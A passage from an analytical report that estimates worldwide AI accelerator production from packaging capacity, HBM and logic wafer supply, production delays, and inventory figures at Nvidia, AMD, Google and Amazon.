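Outside TSMC, the largest reported capacity belongs to OSATs, companies that assemble and test chips for others. The main ones here are Taiwan's ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and the American company Amkor. SPIL has licensed CoWoS-S and has the equipment to build packages like those of the H100 and H200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*. ASE has its own bridge-based process, called FOEB.

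华尔街见闻 gives these monthly capacities:

| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| ASE and SPIL | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Amkor | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 80,000 |

The split is doubtful. DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026), published in late November, forecasts that ASE and SPIL together will overtake Amkor for the first time in 2027, but the table already shows them ahead at the end of 2026. The two sources may define CoWoS-like packaging differently.

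Many of these wafers will not become accelerators. DIGITIMES reports that TSMC gives accelerator customers priority on its own lines, which are full, so orders for server processors are moving to ASE, SPIL and Amkor. AMD's Venice is one of these processors. Multiplying the OSATs' 50,000 wafers by 16 therefore gives only an upper bound on accelerators. TSMC's 98 percent yield also isn't evidence of the yield on another company's lines.

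### Intel's EMIB

Intel's process, EMIB, puts small silicon bridges inside the substrate instead of using a full-size interposer. It needs only a third to a fifth as much silicon as CoWoS, according to 华尔街见闻, and can already support packages of six times the reticle limit. Because EMIB has no interposer wafer, its capacity can't be converted into CoWoS wafers, so an analyst has to count finished packages instead.

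By the same account, Intel's yield has passed 90 percent. At 90 percent, each finished accelerator takes 11 percent more dies and memory to make than it contains, compared with 2 percent more at TSMC's 98 percent. The difference matters when HBM supply limits production, because EMIB could ease a packaging shortage but use more memory per finished accelerator.

Google has reportedly chosen the EMIB-T version for its next accelerator. Nvidia plans to use EMIB in Feynman, the generation after Rubin, and Meta plans to use it in a CPU in 2028. These plans show serious interest, but they don't include production volumes for 2026.

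### Samsung and the Chinese packagers

Samsung offers a comparable process called I-Cube. Patel and colleagues noted in 2023 that the Chinese company Baidu had some advanced accelerators that used it. Samsung also makes HBM, so it could supply both the memory and the packaging for an accelerator that does not appear in TSMC's figures.

In China, JCET is among the companies trying to catch up with TSMC. Huawei's output roughly indicates how much packaging China needs. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate includes about 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, each with two large dies and HBM. If each used as much wafer area as a B300, they would need about 27,000 packaging wafers a year, or 2,200 a month. This is less than 2 percent of TSMC's reported capacity, but it is an estimate of use, and China's capacity may be higher. Leaving this packaging out would barely change an estimate of world production, but it would remove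 nearly all of the packaging from an estimate of China's.

### Panel-level lines

Two square interposers of 14 times the reticle limit fit on a round wafer, but a square panel of the same width would hold four. TSMC is therefore developing CoPoS, which replaces the wafer with a panel. It set up a research line at its subsidiary VisEra in 2025 and plans pilot production in mid-2027, according to TrendForce's June 2026 report. Mass production should follow in 2028 or 2029, and Nvidia's Feynman is expected to be the first product. *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC was speeding up the work. CoPoS should add nothing to commercial output in 2026. Once production starts, its capacity in panels will have to be converted into packages separately.

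### One accelerator, two reported capacities

Different companies can carry out the chip-on-wafer and wafer-on-substrate steps. If TSMC places the dies on the interposer and ASE mounts the result on a substrate, each can truthfully report capacity for one wafer a month. Adding their figures would overstate total capacity at two wafers a month, because both companies are processing the same wafer.

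Suppose TSMC can process 130,000 wafers a month and the OSATs 50,000, but 30,000 of the OSATs' wafers come from TSMC for mounting. The reported capacities add up to 180,000, but this counts those 30,000 wafers twice, so together they can produce only 150,000 wafers of accelerators a month.

Interposers are a third possible source of double counting. Patel and colleagues explain that OSATs have to buy silicon interposers or bridges from a foundry such as Taiwan's UMC. If UMC reports interposer wafers and Amkor reports assembling them, adding the two figures would count the same packages twice.

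TrendForce reported in December 2025 that TSMC had begun outsourcing some products with simpler wiring and that OSATs were moving into the chip-on-wafer step. An OSAT line that once only mounted TSMC's wafers may therefore now be making complete packages. Most published totals do not separate these two kinds of capacity. TrendForce's June report gives a total of nearly 200,000 wafers a month for 2026, with 120,000 to 140,000 from TSMC and 50,000 to 60,000 from OSATs, but does not specify which steps the OSATs perform.

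UBS's total for the end of 2026 is lower, at 160,000. That would fit 50,000 for the OSATs plus 110,000 for TSMC, which was TSMC's original plan before it exceeded it. Two world totals can therefore differ because one uses an outdated figure for TSMC, as well as because of double counting.

### A worldwide ceiling

The simplest way to avoid double counting is to count at the chip-on-wafer step, where compute dies and HBM first come together. Every CoWoS accelerator passes through it once. The procedure is:

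1. List every company that can perform the chip-on-wafer step, including OSATs, Samsung and the Chinese packagers. Record processes without an interposer wafer, such as EMIB, separately in packages.
2. Leave out capacity that covers only interposer production or substrate mounting. If a source does not specify the step, include the capacity in an upper bound and give it a range in a best estimate.
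3. Multiply each company's highest plausible exit rate by 12 for an upper bound, or interpolate between year-ends for a best estimate.
4. Subtract wafers for central processors and switches, but in an upper bound only the smallest number that those products could have used.
5. Multiply by packages per wafer for each product. An upper bound needs the smallest interposer that the lines could be making and a yield of 100 percent.
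6. For packagers with no reliable capacity figure, use another input as the limit. Nobody can package more HBM accelerators than the available stacks allow, whoever owns the line.

For 2026, the high ends of TrendForce's ranges are 140,000 wafers a month at TSMC and 60,000 at the OSATs. That makes 2.4 million wafers over the year, enough for 38 million packages the size of a B300 or 67 million the size of an H100. These totals exclude EMIB, Samsung and China. If half of the OSATs' capacity were used only for mounting wafers already counted at TSMC, the B300 figure would fall by 5.8 million, which is almost the number of accelerators Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

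## Accelerators that use neither HBM nor advanced packaging

Some accelerators need neither HBM nor advanced packaging, because they use memory that doesn't have to sit beside the compute die on an interposer. The supply of HBM and packaging therefore doesn't limit their production, and an estimate of world output based on HBM alone would miss all of them.

### What replaces HBM

Designers have three main substitutes for HBM: memory built into the compute die, the graphics memory used in gaming cards, and the low-power memory used in phones.

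| Accelerator | Memory | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPU | 500 MB on the die | In full production since August 2026 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB on the wafer | On sale |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 | 96 GB of graphics memory | On sale since 2025 |
| Nvidia Rubin CPX | 128 GB of graphics memory | Withdrawn in March 2026 |
| Qualcomm AI200 | 768 GB of low-power memory per card | Announced in 2025 for sale in 2026 |
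| Intel Crescent Island | 160 GB of low-power memory | Announced in 2025, with samples planned for late 2026 |

On-die memory, called SRAM, is extremely fast but takes up a lot of silicon. The start-up Groq built its language processing unit (LPU) around SRAM, and Nvidia licensed Groq's technology for $20 billion in December 2025. In *Nvidia*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) describe the Groq 3 as a single die near the reticle limit, made on Samsung's 4-nanometre process. Nvidia announced full production of the chip in August.

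Cerebras, another American company, makes one processor from each wafer instead of cutting the wafer into many chips. Each WSE-3 processor measures 46,225 square millimetres, about 29 times the silicon area of a B200, according to figures in Cerebras's prospectus. Sacra, a research firm, reports that a new system with three WSE-3 Turbo processors, a faster version made on TSMC's 5-nanometre process, began shipping in the third quarter of 2026.

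Cerebras's sales are still small. Its hardware revenue that quarter was $68.9 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). At an assumed $1 million per processor, that is about 69 processors, which require the same number of good wafers. This estimate excludes the processors in Cerebras's own cloud, which brought in twice as much revenue.

A count of finished accelerators should not include the AI200 and Crescent Island just because they have been announced. Low-power memory removes one reason for an interposer, but a design with several compute dies may still need advanced packaging to join them. Huawei's 950PR, which has two compute dies and probably no HBM, may be one example.

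Patel and colleagues expect Groq's next chip, the LP40, to have no HBM but to use CoWoS-R advanced packaging and TSMC's scarce 3-nanometre process. It may also have ordinary DRAM bonded on top of the compute die.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model handles text in short pieces called tokens. It first processes the whole prompt, in a phase called prefill, and then generates its answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode. During prefill, a chip can fetch each of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) once and apply it to every token in the prompt, but during decode it has to fetch the weights again for each new token. *WaferLLM* (He, Huang et al., 2025) therefore describes decode as limited by memory bandwidth.

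The difference can be calculated. Each weight requires two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. If a weight takes up b bytes and the chip processes T tokens together, it performs 2T/b operations for each byte it reads. To keep a chip with peak rate R and memory bandwidth B fully busy, T must be at least

T = bR / (2B)

| Chip | Peak rate (trillion operations/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Tokens needed |
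|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin CPX | 20,000 (4-bit) | 2 | 2,500 |
| Rubin, as planned in 2025 | 33,300 (4-bit) | 20.5 | about 400 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 1,200 (8-bit) | 150 | 4 |

A long prompt easily contains 2,500 tokens, so the CPX would have done prefill well despite its slow memory. Generating an answer for a single user processes only one token at a time, which suits the LPU. The formula omits the record of earlier text, which the model has to read along with the weights.

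Serving many users at once raises T during decode, but it does so less in the many large models that are divided into "experts", because each token passes through only a few of them. In one trace from *Trillion-Parameter MoE in a Box* (Xia, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 16 tokens activated about 52 experts per layer on average, and more than half of those experts handled a single token.

### How serving systems divide the work

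The simplest arrangement uses separate chips for prefill and decode. The prefill chips process the prompt and send the decode chips a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the decode chips don't have to recompute them. Amazon plans to use its Trainium chips for prefill and Cerebras's WSE-3 for decode, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Nvidia had planned the reverse, with the cheaper CPX doing prefill and ordinary Rubins doing decode. SemiAnalysis argued that expensive HBM was wasted on prefill. In March 2026, Nvidia's Ian Buck said the company had pulled the CPX to concentrate on decode with the LPU and might return to the idea in the next generation, according to a transcript published by Tom's Hardware (2026).

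The LPU system, called LPX, divides the decode phase itself. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (2026) explains the steps:

1. Rubin GPUs process the prompt and store the key-value cache in their HBM.
2. For each new token, the GPUs perform attention, the part of each layer that looks back at earlier text.
3. They send the small intermediate result to the LPUs, which hold the weights of the feed-forward part of the layer in SRAM.
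4. The LPUs return their result, and the GPUs continue with the next layer.

Feed-forward weights suit a chip with a small, fixed memory because, unlike the key-value cache, they don't grow with the length of the text. But storing them still takes many chips. StorageReview calculates that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, has about 669 billion feed-forward parameters. At one byte each, they would fill more than five LPX racks, each with 256 LPUs and a total of 128 gigabytes of SRAM. One copy of the model would therefore need six racks, or 1,536 LPUs, plus GPUs for attention.

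Cerebras's processors can run the whole decode phase. He et al. measured 2,700 tokens per second for one user when running an 8-billion-parameter model on the older WSE-2. Decoding was nearly 40 times faster than on Nvidia's A100, but only 1.7 times as energy-efficient.

### Training

LPUs are poorly suited to training. 권 (2026), in *엔비디아, '삼성 생산' 추론칩 '그록3' 양산 돌입…네비우스 첫 고객*, reports that Nvidia uses GPUs for training instead. Memory capacity is one obstacle. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. Holding that much data would take the HBM of 56 B300s or the SRAM of 32,000 LPUs.

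Cerebras is an exception. Its *Prospectus Summary* lists training large frontier models among the ways customers use its systems. For larger jobs, customers can use a special switch to link several systems to MemoryX, a separate storage system (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The RTX Pro 6000 can also train models, but it is a poor choice for the largest ones because it lacks the fast links that join Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

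Decode chips could also contribute to training indirectly. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from their scores. LPUs could help generate the answers while GPUs update the weights.

### What 10,000 wafers a month would make

Wang (2026), in *Samsung Foundry sees higher 4nm volumes as Nvidia ramps Groq 3*, puts Samsung's wafer input for the Groq 3 at about 10,000 a month, rising above 15,000 in 2027. With about 60 near-reticle dies per wafer and a yield of 80 percent, a full year at 10,000 wafers a month gives

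10,000 × 12 × 60 × 0.8 = 5.76 million LPUs

That is almost as many as the 5.9 million accelerators Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 from its HBM supply. At 1,200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, each LPU equals about 0.61 H100s, so the total is about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, which is 15 percent of Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia and four times its figure for Huawei.

The yield comes from DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA甫宣布Groq 3 LPX量產 三星4奈米LPU良率傳突破80%* (2026), which relays a report of more than 80 percent for the LPU. For 80 percent of dies this size to have no defects, the Poisson model would require a density of only 0.03 defects per square centimetre. The reported yield more likely includes dies with repaired memory, since SRAM can have spare rows to replace faulty ones. The year's output would be about 2 million H100-equivalents at 0.1 defects per square centimetre with no repair, and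 4.4 million with a perfect yield.

The wafer figure is a bigger worry. 3DTested (2026) reports an increase from about 9,000 to 15,000 wafers without saying what period these totals cover. If they were annual, output would be only 260,000 to 440,000 H100-equivalents. Wang gives a monthly figure, but it implies 22,500 LPX racks a year, or more than one for every four racks that Nvidia could fill with its 5.9 million HBM accelerators. That is a lot for a new product whose first named customer, the cloud company Nebius, has not disclosed the size of its order.

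H100-equivalents also describe these chips badly. The same 5.76 million LPUs can be compared with H100s in three ways:

| Measure | One LPU | One H100 | H100s needed to match a year's LPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,200 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 3.5 million |
| Memory capacity | 0.5 GB | 80 GB | 36,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 150 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 258 million |

### The inputs that still limit them

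Logic wafers are the most important remaining limit. Patel and colleagues argue that the LPU lets Nvidia expand without using any of its TSMC or HBM allocations. However, 张 reports in *三年首次！三星晶圆代工6月实现扭亏为盈，4nm工艺良率已提高到约80%* that Samsung also makes the base dies for its HBM4 on the 4-nanometre process. If a base die measures 11 by 11 millimetres, the wafer used to make 48 LPUs could instead supply base dies for about 60 Rubins. Wang describes Samsung's 4-nanometre capacity as tight, so LPUs and HBM4 base dies may compete for it.

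Cerebras's access to wafers is even less assured. It buys manufacturing through individual purchase orders, and its suppliers have not committed to any capacity or volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO*.

The LPU also needs ordinary memory off the chip. Patel and colleagues expect each group of 16 LPUs to have one Intel central processor and two programmable chips called FPGAs, each with up to 256 gigabytes of DDR5. A year's output of 5.76 million LPUs would need 360,000 central processors, 720,000 FPGAs and up to 184 million gigabytes of DDR5. That maximum equals the HBM capacity of 640,000 B300s, though it would take far fewer memory wafers. An analyst could check a claimed LPU total against sales of the FPGAs, which have fewer possible suppliers than memory.

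Every packaged chip also needs a substrate and time on a tester. The number of testers required is

testers = dies × minutes per die / minutes in a year

If each die took ten minutes to test, the 7.2 million dies on a year's wafers would keep 137 testers busy around the clock. A shortage of substrates or testers can limit output, but their supply gives only a loose upper bound on accelerator production because many other chips use them too.

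### A small leak, or where production goes next?

These chips can reasonably be treated as a minor correction to an HBM-based estimate. An LPX rack has about 1/160 of the memory of an NVL72 rack and roughly a quarter of a Rubin rack's 8-bit computing power, although ServeTheHome calls both tiny by comparison. More importantly, Patel and colleagues consider LPUs uneconomical for serving models at scale on their own. If each LPX rack needs GPUs beside it, HBM still limits how many LPX racks are useful. Nvidia has also withdrawn the CPX, and the LP40 will need CoWoS again.

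Cerebras could grow a lot without changing this picture much. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI plans to buy 2 gigawatts of Cerebras capacity by 2030. At an assumed 25 kilowatts per processor, that would take 80,000 good wafers over several years, as many as Samsung reportedly starts for Groq in eight months.

However, companies would have a large incentive to build chips like the CPX if HBM became harder to get. HBM takes three times as much wafer area per bit as DDR5, or four times by the estimate of SemiAnalysis's founder in Wallstreetcn's *The hottest chip research institution! SemiAnalysis founder* (2026). The memory wafers behind one Rubin's 288 gigabytes could therefore supply roughly 860 to 1,150 gigabytes of DDR5. That would be enough memory for seven to nine chips like the CPX, which together would have four to five times the Rubin's peak computing power. The real gain would be smaller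 because the CPX uses graphics memory, which is less dense than DDR5. SemiAnalysis expected the CPX to shift demand from HBM to graphics memory, according to Wallstreetcn's *SemiAnalysis details NVIDIA's new chip "Rubin CPX"* (2025).

Better memory systems could also let these chips handle decode. Xia and colleagues modelled a machine that keeps a trillion-parameter model's weights in fast flash memory and everything else in low-power DRAM. It took at most 10 percent longer than a reference design with HBM, and it might work with ordinary packaging. But this was a simulation with eight concurrent sessions, so it is weak evidence about large data centres.

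Export controls may add to the incentive. The Information reported that Nvidia was preparing to ship LPUs to China and that the chips needed no changes to comply with US rules. Nvidia denied that it planned to sell LPUs there or make a China-specific version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*.

The argument that HBM-based estimates miss little computing power is convincing for training the largest models, since accelerators with HBM still do most of that training, but it is much weaker for serving them. If Wang's wafer figure is right, LPUs alone already add about 15 percent to Nvidia's computing power, and half of Huawei's estimated output for 2026 probably has no HBM. An upper limit based on HBM supply therefore needs a second limit, based on logic wafers, for chips without HBM.

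That second ceiling is as loose as the earlier ones based on logic wafers. If all 2.2 million 5-nanometre wafers TSMC made in 2025 had carried dies like the LPU's, with perfect yield, they would have supplied about 80 million H100-equivalents, more than three times Nvidia's estimated output for 2026.

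## Production delays, unfinished chips and stockpiles

The ceilings so far match a year's supply of each input with the same year's accelerators. But an accelerator finished in January contains compute dies from the previous year, and one finished in December may not be sold until the following year. When production is growing quickly, these delays can shift an annual estimate by hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

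### From wafer start to delivery

An accelerator made at TSMC goes through these stages:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Logic wafer fabrication | about 11–17 weeks |
| Wafer test and dicing | 1–4 weeks |
| CoWoS packaging, final assembly and test | about 8 weeks (range 6–10) |
| Server assembly | no reliable public range |

The fabrication time comes from a rule of thumb of one to one and a half days for each patterned layer, with about 80 layers in a 5-nanometre process. The other ranges come from Epoch AI. Together, these estimates add up to 18 to 31 weeks, or about four to seven months, from wafer start to finished accelerator.

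HBM has to be ready by the time packaging begins. Epoch AI allows 8 to 16 weeks between its use and the sale.

Server assembly is hard to date because it can happen after Nvidia records the sale. Nvidia lists server manufacturers, distributors and system integrators among its direct customers. An accelerator still in one of their factories has left Nvidia's inventory but has not reached a data centre.

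The right delay depends on which stage of production the supply figure measures. TSMC's revenue comes from finished wafers, which Epoch AI dates to about ten weeks before the accelerators are sold, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks. In quarterly data, 10/13 of the logic for one quarter's sales therefore belongs to the previous quarter. If Nvidia sold 130,000 accelerators in the second quarter, TSMC would have finished the wafers for 100,000 of them in the first. A supply figure based on wafer starts would need the full delay of four to seven months.

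In a shorter account of its data, Epoch AI uses a different delay, placing logic fabrication 16 weeks before shipment. It estimates there that the four large American designers used about 12 percent of advanced logic in 2025, rather than 10 percent. The two accounts also differ in other assumptions, so the delay may explain only part of the difference between the estimates.

### Eight months at SMIC

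JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with around three months at TSMC on similar nodes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). One likely reason is that SMIC has no extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so it must print the finest layers in several passes.

The comparison may exaggerate the gap. Testing and packaging alone take 9 to 12 weeks by Epoch AI's central estimates, so a three-month total would leave TSMC one to four weeks to make the wafer. The three-month figure probably covers only fabrication, or a product with simpler packaging.

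If the eight-month figure is right, the Ascend chips finished in 2026 come from wafers that SMIC started between May 2025 and April 2026. Most of the wafers SMIC starts in 2026 would not become accelerators until 2027.

A slower line also holds more unfinished chips. At a steady rate of production,

work in progress = monthly output × months in production

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 works out to 125,000 a month. About a million would be unfinished at any moment if each chip took eight months to produce, and 375,000 if each took three.

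### A two-month delay when capacity doubles

Suppose packaging capacity rises in a straight line from 100,000 accelerators a month at the start of a year to 200,000 at the end. The lines can take in 1.8 million accelerators that year. If each accelerator takes two months to finish, the 383,000 that enter in November and December come out the following year. The year's output instead includes the 183,000 that entered in the last two months of the previous year, assuming capacity was already growing at the same pace. Output is therefore 1.6 million, 11 percent less than the 1.8 million taken in.

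When capacity grows by a constant percentage instead, there is a simple formula. If it multiplies by G each year and the delay is L months,

output = year's capacity × G^(−L/12)

If capacity doubles in a year, a two-month delay again puts output 11 percent below capacity, and SMIC's eight-month delay puts it 37 percent below. If capacity is flat, the delay doesn't change annual output.

The effect is about as large in real data. Moving the earlier straight-line estimate of TSMC's 2025 CoWoS capacity back two months reduces it from 645,000 wafers to about 582,000. At 16 packages per wafer, that is about a million fewer B300s. Epoch AI makes a similar adjustment for HBM, which lowers the 2025 market from $35 billion to about $31.6 billion.

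### Stocks and flows

Two equations keep track of where the chips are. Both count in accelerators, so two B300 compute dies count as one unit.

work in progress at end = work in progress at start + C − X − F

finished stock at end = finished stock at start + F − S

C is the number of accelerators that the dies on newly completed wafers could supply, X is the number lost in packaging, F is the number finished and S is the number delivered. Combining the equations gives

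S = C − X − (increase in work in progress) − (increase in finished stock)

Take an invented quarter in which C is 1.3 million and X is 40,000:

| | Start of quarter | End of quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Work in progress | 900,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Finished stock | 300,000 | 360,000 |

Work in progress grew by 200,000, so the factories finished 1,300,000 − 40,000 − 200,000 = 1,060,000 accelerators. Finished stock grew by 60,000, so the company delivered 1,000,000. Using deliveries as the production figure would underestimate production by 6 percent, and using completed wafers would overestimate it by 23 percent.

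Opening stocks matter as much as flows. Huawei's stockpiled dies, for example, belong in its opening work in progress. The equations end at delivery and don't cover what happens to installed chips.

### Turning inventory dollars into chips

At its financial year-end on January 25, 2026, Nvidia had $21.4 billion of inventory in three categories:

| Category | Value | Epoch AI's main assumption |
|---|---|---|
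| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | 50% of the GPU-related part is HBM (range 30–70%) |
| Work in process | $8.8 billion | 70% of units have reached packaging (range 55–82%) |
| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | Completed accelerators, including unsold H200s |

Some of this inventory is networking equipment and other products. Epoch AI assumes that GPUs make up 70 to 80 percent of it, the same as their share of Nvidia's revenue. It then divides the value of the GPU inventory by the cost of making each accelerator, because companies value inventory at cost under accounting rules.

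A B300 shows how to build up such a cost. Two compute dies cost about $830 if a $17,500 wafer has 60 dies and 70 percent of them work. The memory costs $4,320 at an illustrative $15 per gigabyte, and a sixteenth of a $17,000 packaging wafer costs about $1,060. Dividing the total by a packaging yield of 95 percent and adding $700 for other components gives

(830 + 4,320 + 1,060) / 0.95 + 700 ≈ $7,200

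This cost is less than a fifth of the roughly $40,000 selling price used earlier, so dividing inventory by the selling price would miss more than four-fifths of the chips. Memory makes up over 60 percent of the cost, so an error in the memory price also causes an error in the estimated number of chips.

**Finished goods.** Reuters' *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025) reported 700,000 unsold H200s. Epoch AI values them at $3,480 each and subtracts the total, about $2.45 billion, from the $8.8 billion. If GPUs account for 75 percent of what remains, that leaves about $4.8 billion of Blackwells. Epoch AI allocates three-quarters of this to B300s and the rest to B200s. At $7,200 for a B300 and about $5,700 for a B200, which has less memory, that comes to about 490,000 B300s and 210,000 B200s. Taking the 75 percent before subtracting the H200s would lower the Blackwell total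 from 700,000 to about 610,000.

**Work in process.** Some unfinished GPUs are bare dies worth $830 per accelerator, while others have memory and packaging and are worth about $6,500. Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent are in the second group, because a GPU spends one to four weeks in work in process before packaging and about eight weeks after packaging starts. If all the GPU-related work in process were B300s, this 70/30 split would mean about 1.4 million units. Epoch AI's shorter account assumes a 50/50 split, which would mean 1.8 million. The number with memory attached would be similar in both cases, at about 960,000 and 900,000, because those units account for most of the value. The choice of split therefore affects estimates of logic use much more than estimates of HBM use.

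On Epoch AI's assumptions, about $1.4 billion of the raw materials category was HBM, enough for 330,000 B300s at the same price. This memory had not yet been built into accelerators, so counting it as finished chips would overstate total production.

An analyst also has to avoid counting inventory twice. Most chips that were unfinished in January were sold in the following months, so they appear in those months' sales. Epoch AI already had AMD's sales for the first quarter of 2026, so it left out work in process and added only finished chips that were still unsold in March. That estimate is rough, because Epoch AI puts AI accelerators at anywhere from 15 to 70 percent of AMD's inventory.

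### Nvidia's inventory in July 2026

Nvidia's inventory more than doubled in a year. It rose from $15.0 billion in July 2025 to $19.8 billion in October, according to a copy of the company's financial commentary on Boardroom Alpha. Nvidia reported inventory of $25.8 billion in April 2026 and $31.6 billion on July 26.

Most of the recent growth in Nvidia's inventory reflects a larger business rather than a buildup of unsold chips. Inventory equalled 16.4 weeks of the quarter's cost of revenue in April and 17.0 weeks in July. But sales alone understate what Nvidia was acquiring from its suppliers. In the July quarter, its cost of revenue was $24.1 billion and its inventory grew by $5.8 billion, so its purchases and production were about 24 percent larger than its sales, with both measured at cost.

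Work in process grew by 52 percent between January and July, from $8.8 billion to $13.4 billion. The number of unfinished chips probably grew by less. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported $20 billion of Rubin sales in the next quarter. With a ten-week delay, TSMC must have finished most of the logic for those products before the end of July. Rubin uses more expensive logic wafers and HBM4, so each accelerator adds more to the value of inventory. If the average cost per unit rose by 20 percent, the number of units rose by only 26 percent.

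Nvidia's raw materials inventory grew even faster, by 75 percent in one quarter to $6.65 billion in April, according to the data site OpenCapital. Nvidia may have been stockpiling memory, but higher memory prices would also raise the inventory's value.

Purchase commitments are much larger than inventory and should stay out of the calculation. Nvidia's supply commitments were $279 billion in July and $390 billion by late October, according to secwatch.observer. These are mostly multi-year agreements for memory and manufacturing capacity. In July, only $92 billion of the $279 billion fell within the financial year ending in January 2027.

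### The stranded H20s

Nvidia was selling about 350,000 H20s a quarter when the US licence requirement of April 2025 blocked sales of its remaining stock. Epoch AI infers from the $1.9 billion write-down that this stock was 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which implies a production cost of roughly $2,700 to $3,200 each.

In July, Reuters' sources independently put the stock at 600,000 to 700,000, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips from TSMC due to robust China demand*. Few inventory estimates can be compared with a reported count, and the match here is good evidence that the costs are about right. However, Epoch AI made its estimate after the count was public, so this was not a blind test. Some of the write-down could also have covered parts or unfinished chips.

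The figures would no longer match if an analyst used the selling price. Reuters reported prices of 1.2 million yuan for an eight-chip H20 module and 1.5 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 module, with each H200 selling for about $27,000. The ratio of the module prices implies about $21,600 per H20, so $1.9 billion would buy only 88,000 H20s.

Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia finished about 9 percent of the stranded H20s in December 2024 and the rest between January and April 2025, with March the busiest month at 31 percent. A meaningful share of their logic, memory and packaging should therefore be counted in the last quarter of 2024. Counting all these inputs in the quarter of the write-down would put them up to two quarters too late.

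The US government allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025. Nvidia reportedly ordered another 300,000 H20s from TSMC, though Jensen Huang said that restarting the supply chain would take nine months, according to TrendForce. The expected Chinese orders did not arrive. H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. At the price above, that is about 2,300 chips.

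A write-down lowers the recorded value of chips without removing them from the warehouse. An analyst estimating chip numbers from the value of Nvidia's January 2026 inventory would therefore miss any written-down H20s still there. AMD similarly took an $800 million write-down on its MI308X chips in 2025, then reversed $360 million of it after receiving export licences and selling some of the chips. Epoch AI counts the whole batch as production at the time AMD made it, and excludes the later sales to avoid counting those chips twice.

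### The 700,000 H200s

In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a much stronger accelerator, to China. Reuters reported at the end of the month that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, nearly three times what Nvidia had in stock. About 100,000 of those in stock were GH200s, which combine a Hopper GPU with one of Nvidia's central processors. Nvidia had asked TSMC to make more H200s, and Reuters's sources expected work to start in the second quarter of 2026.

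Two unnamed people gave Reuters the 700,000 figure, and Nvidia's accounts provide only a weak check on it. At Epoch AI's cost per chip, 700,000 H200s would make up about 28 percent of the value of the finished goods reported in January. But that value could have covered up to 2.5 million H200s if the inventory had contained nothing else.

Dating the H200s takes more guesswork than dating the H20s. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia finished 45 percent of them in the third quarter of 2025. Its reasoning is that chips from early in the year would probably have been sold, while Blackwell had displaced much of the older production by the fourth quarter. Its full estimate is:

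| Quarter of 2025 | Share | H200s finished |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15% | 105,000 |
| Second | 22% | 154,000 |
| Third | 45% | 315,000 |
| Fourth | 18% | 126,000 |

The planned exports stalled, and Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that no H200s had shipped to China under the new licences. US rules required buyers to use the chips inside China, but Beijing had told companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations. In its November sales forecast, Nvidia still assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China.

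Nvidia may have sold the H200s elsewhere, so their location is uncertain. But the case weakens Epoch AI's general assumption that Nvidia sells its finished chips within about a quarter. The assumption is reasonable for Blackwells, which customers were waiting for, but not for a product whose main buyers need permission from two governments.

### Stocks at Google, Amazon and their suppliers

This method does not work for Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainiums. Outside partners handle much of their manufacturing, so finished but unshipped chips don't appear on Google's or Amazon's balance sheets. They may appear on a supplier's, but Google's partner Broadcom also has other customers and products. Google and Amazon install the chips in their own data centres, so there are no sales to outside customers to count.

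Epoch AI therefore has to extrapolate from its estimates for 2025, when Amazon received 210,000, 250,000, 290,000 and 335,000 Trainium2s in the four quarters. It extends that growth to get about 390,000 for the first quarter of 2026, with an assumed error of 30 percent either way. If suppliers built 390,000 but delivered only 300,000, the other 90,000 would not appear in any public account.

For Google, Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's forecast of $10.7 billion in AI chip revenue for its second fiscal quarter of 2026. It subtracts 40 percent for networking chips and attributes 85 percent of the rest to TPUs, or about $5.5 billion. After adjusting for the different quarter dates, it estimates 441,000 TPUs in the first calendar quarter, with a 90 percent range of 261,000 to 628,000. These figures help identify the inputs used in late 2025, but they exclude chips and memory that suppliers were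 holding for later. Epoch AI therefore thinks it probably underestimates the share of supply that Google and Amazon used, especially for HBM.

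## Combining the inputs into one estimate with honest error bars

The smallest of the three ceilings gives an estimate of how many accelerators Nvidia could have made in 2025. Calculating the ceilings requires a product mix, because an H200 and a B300 use very different amounts of memory and packaging.

### A full estimate for 2025

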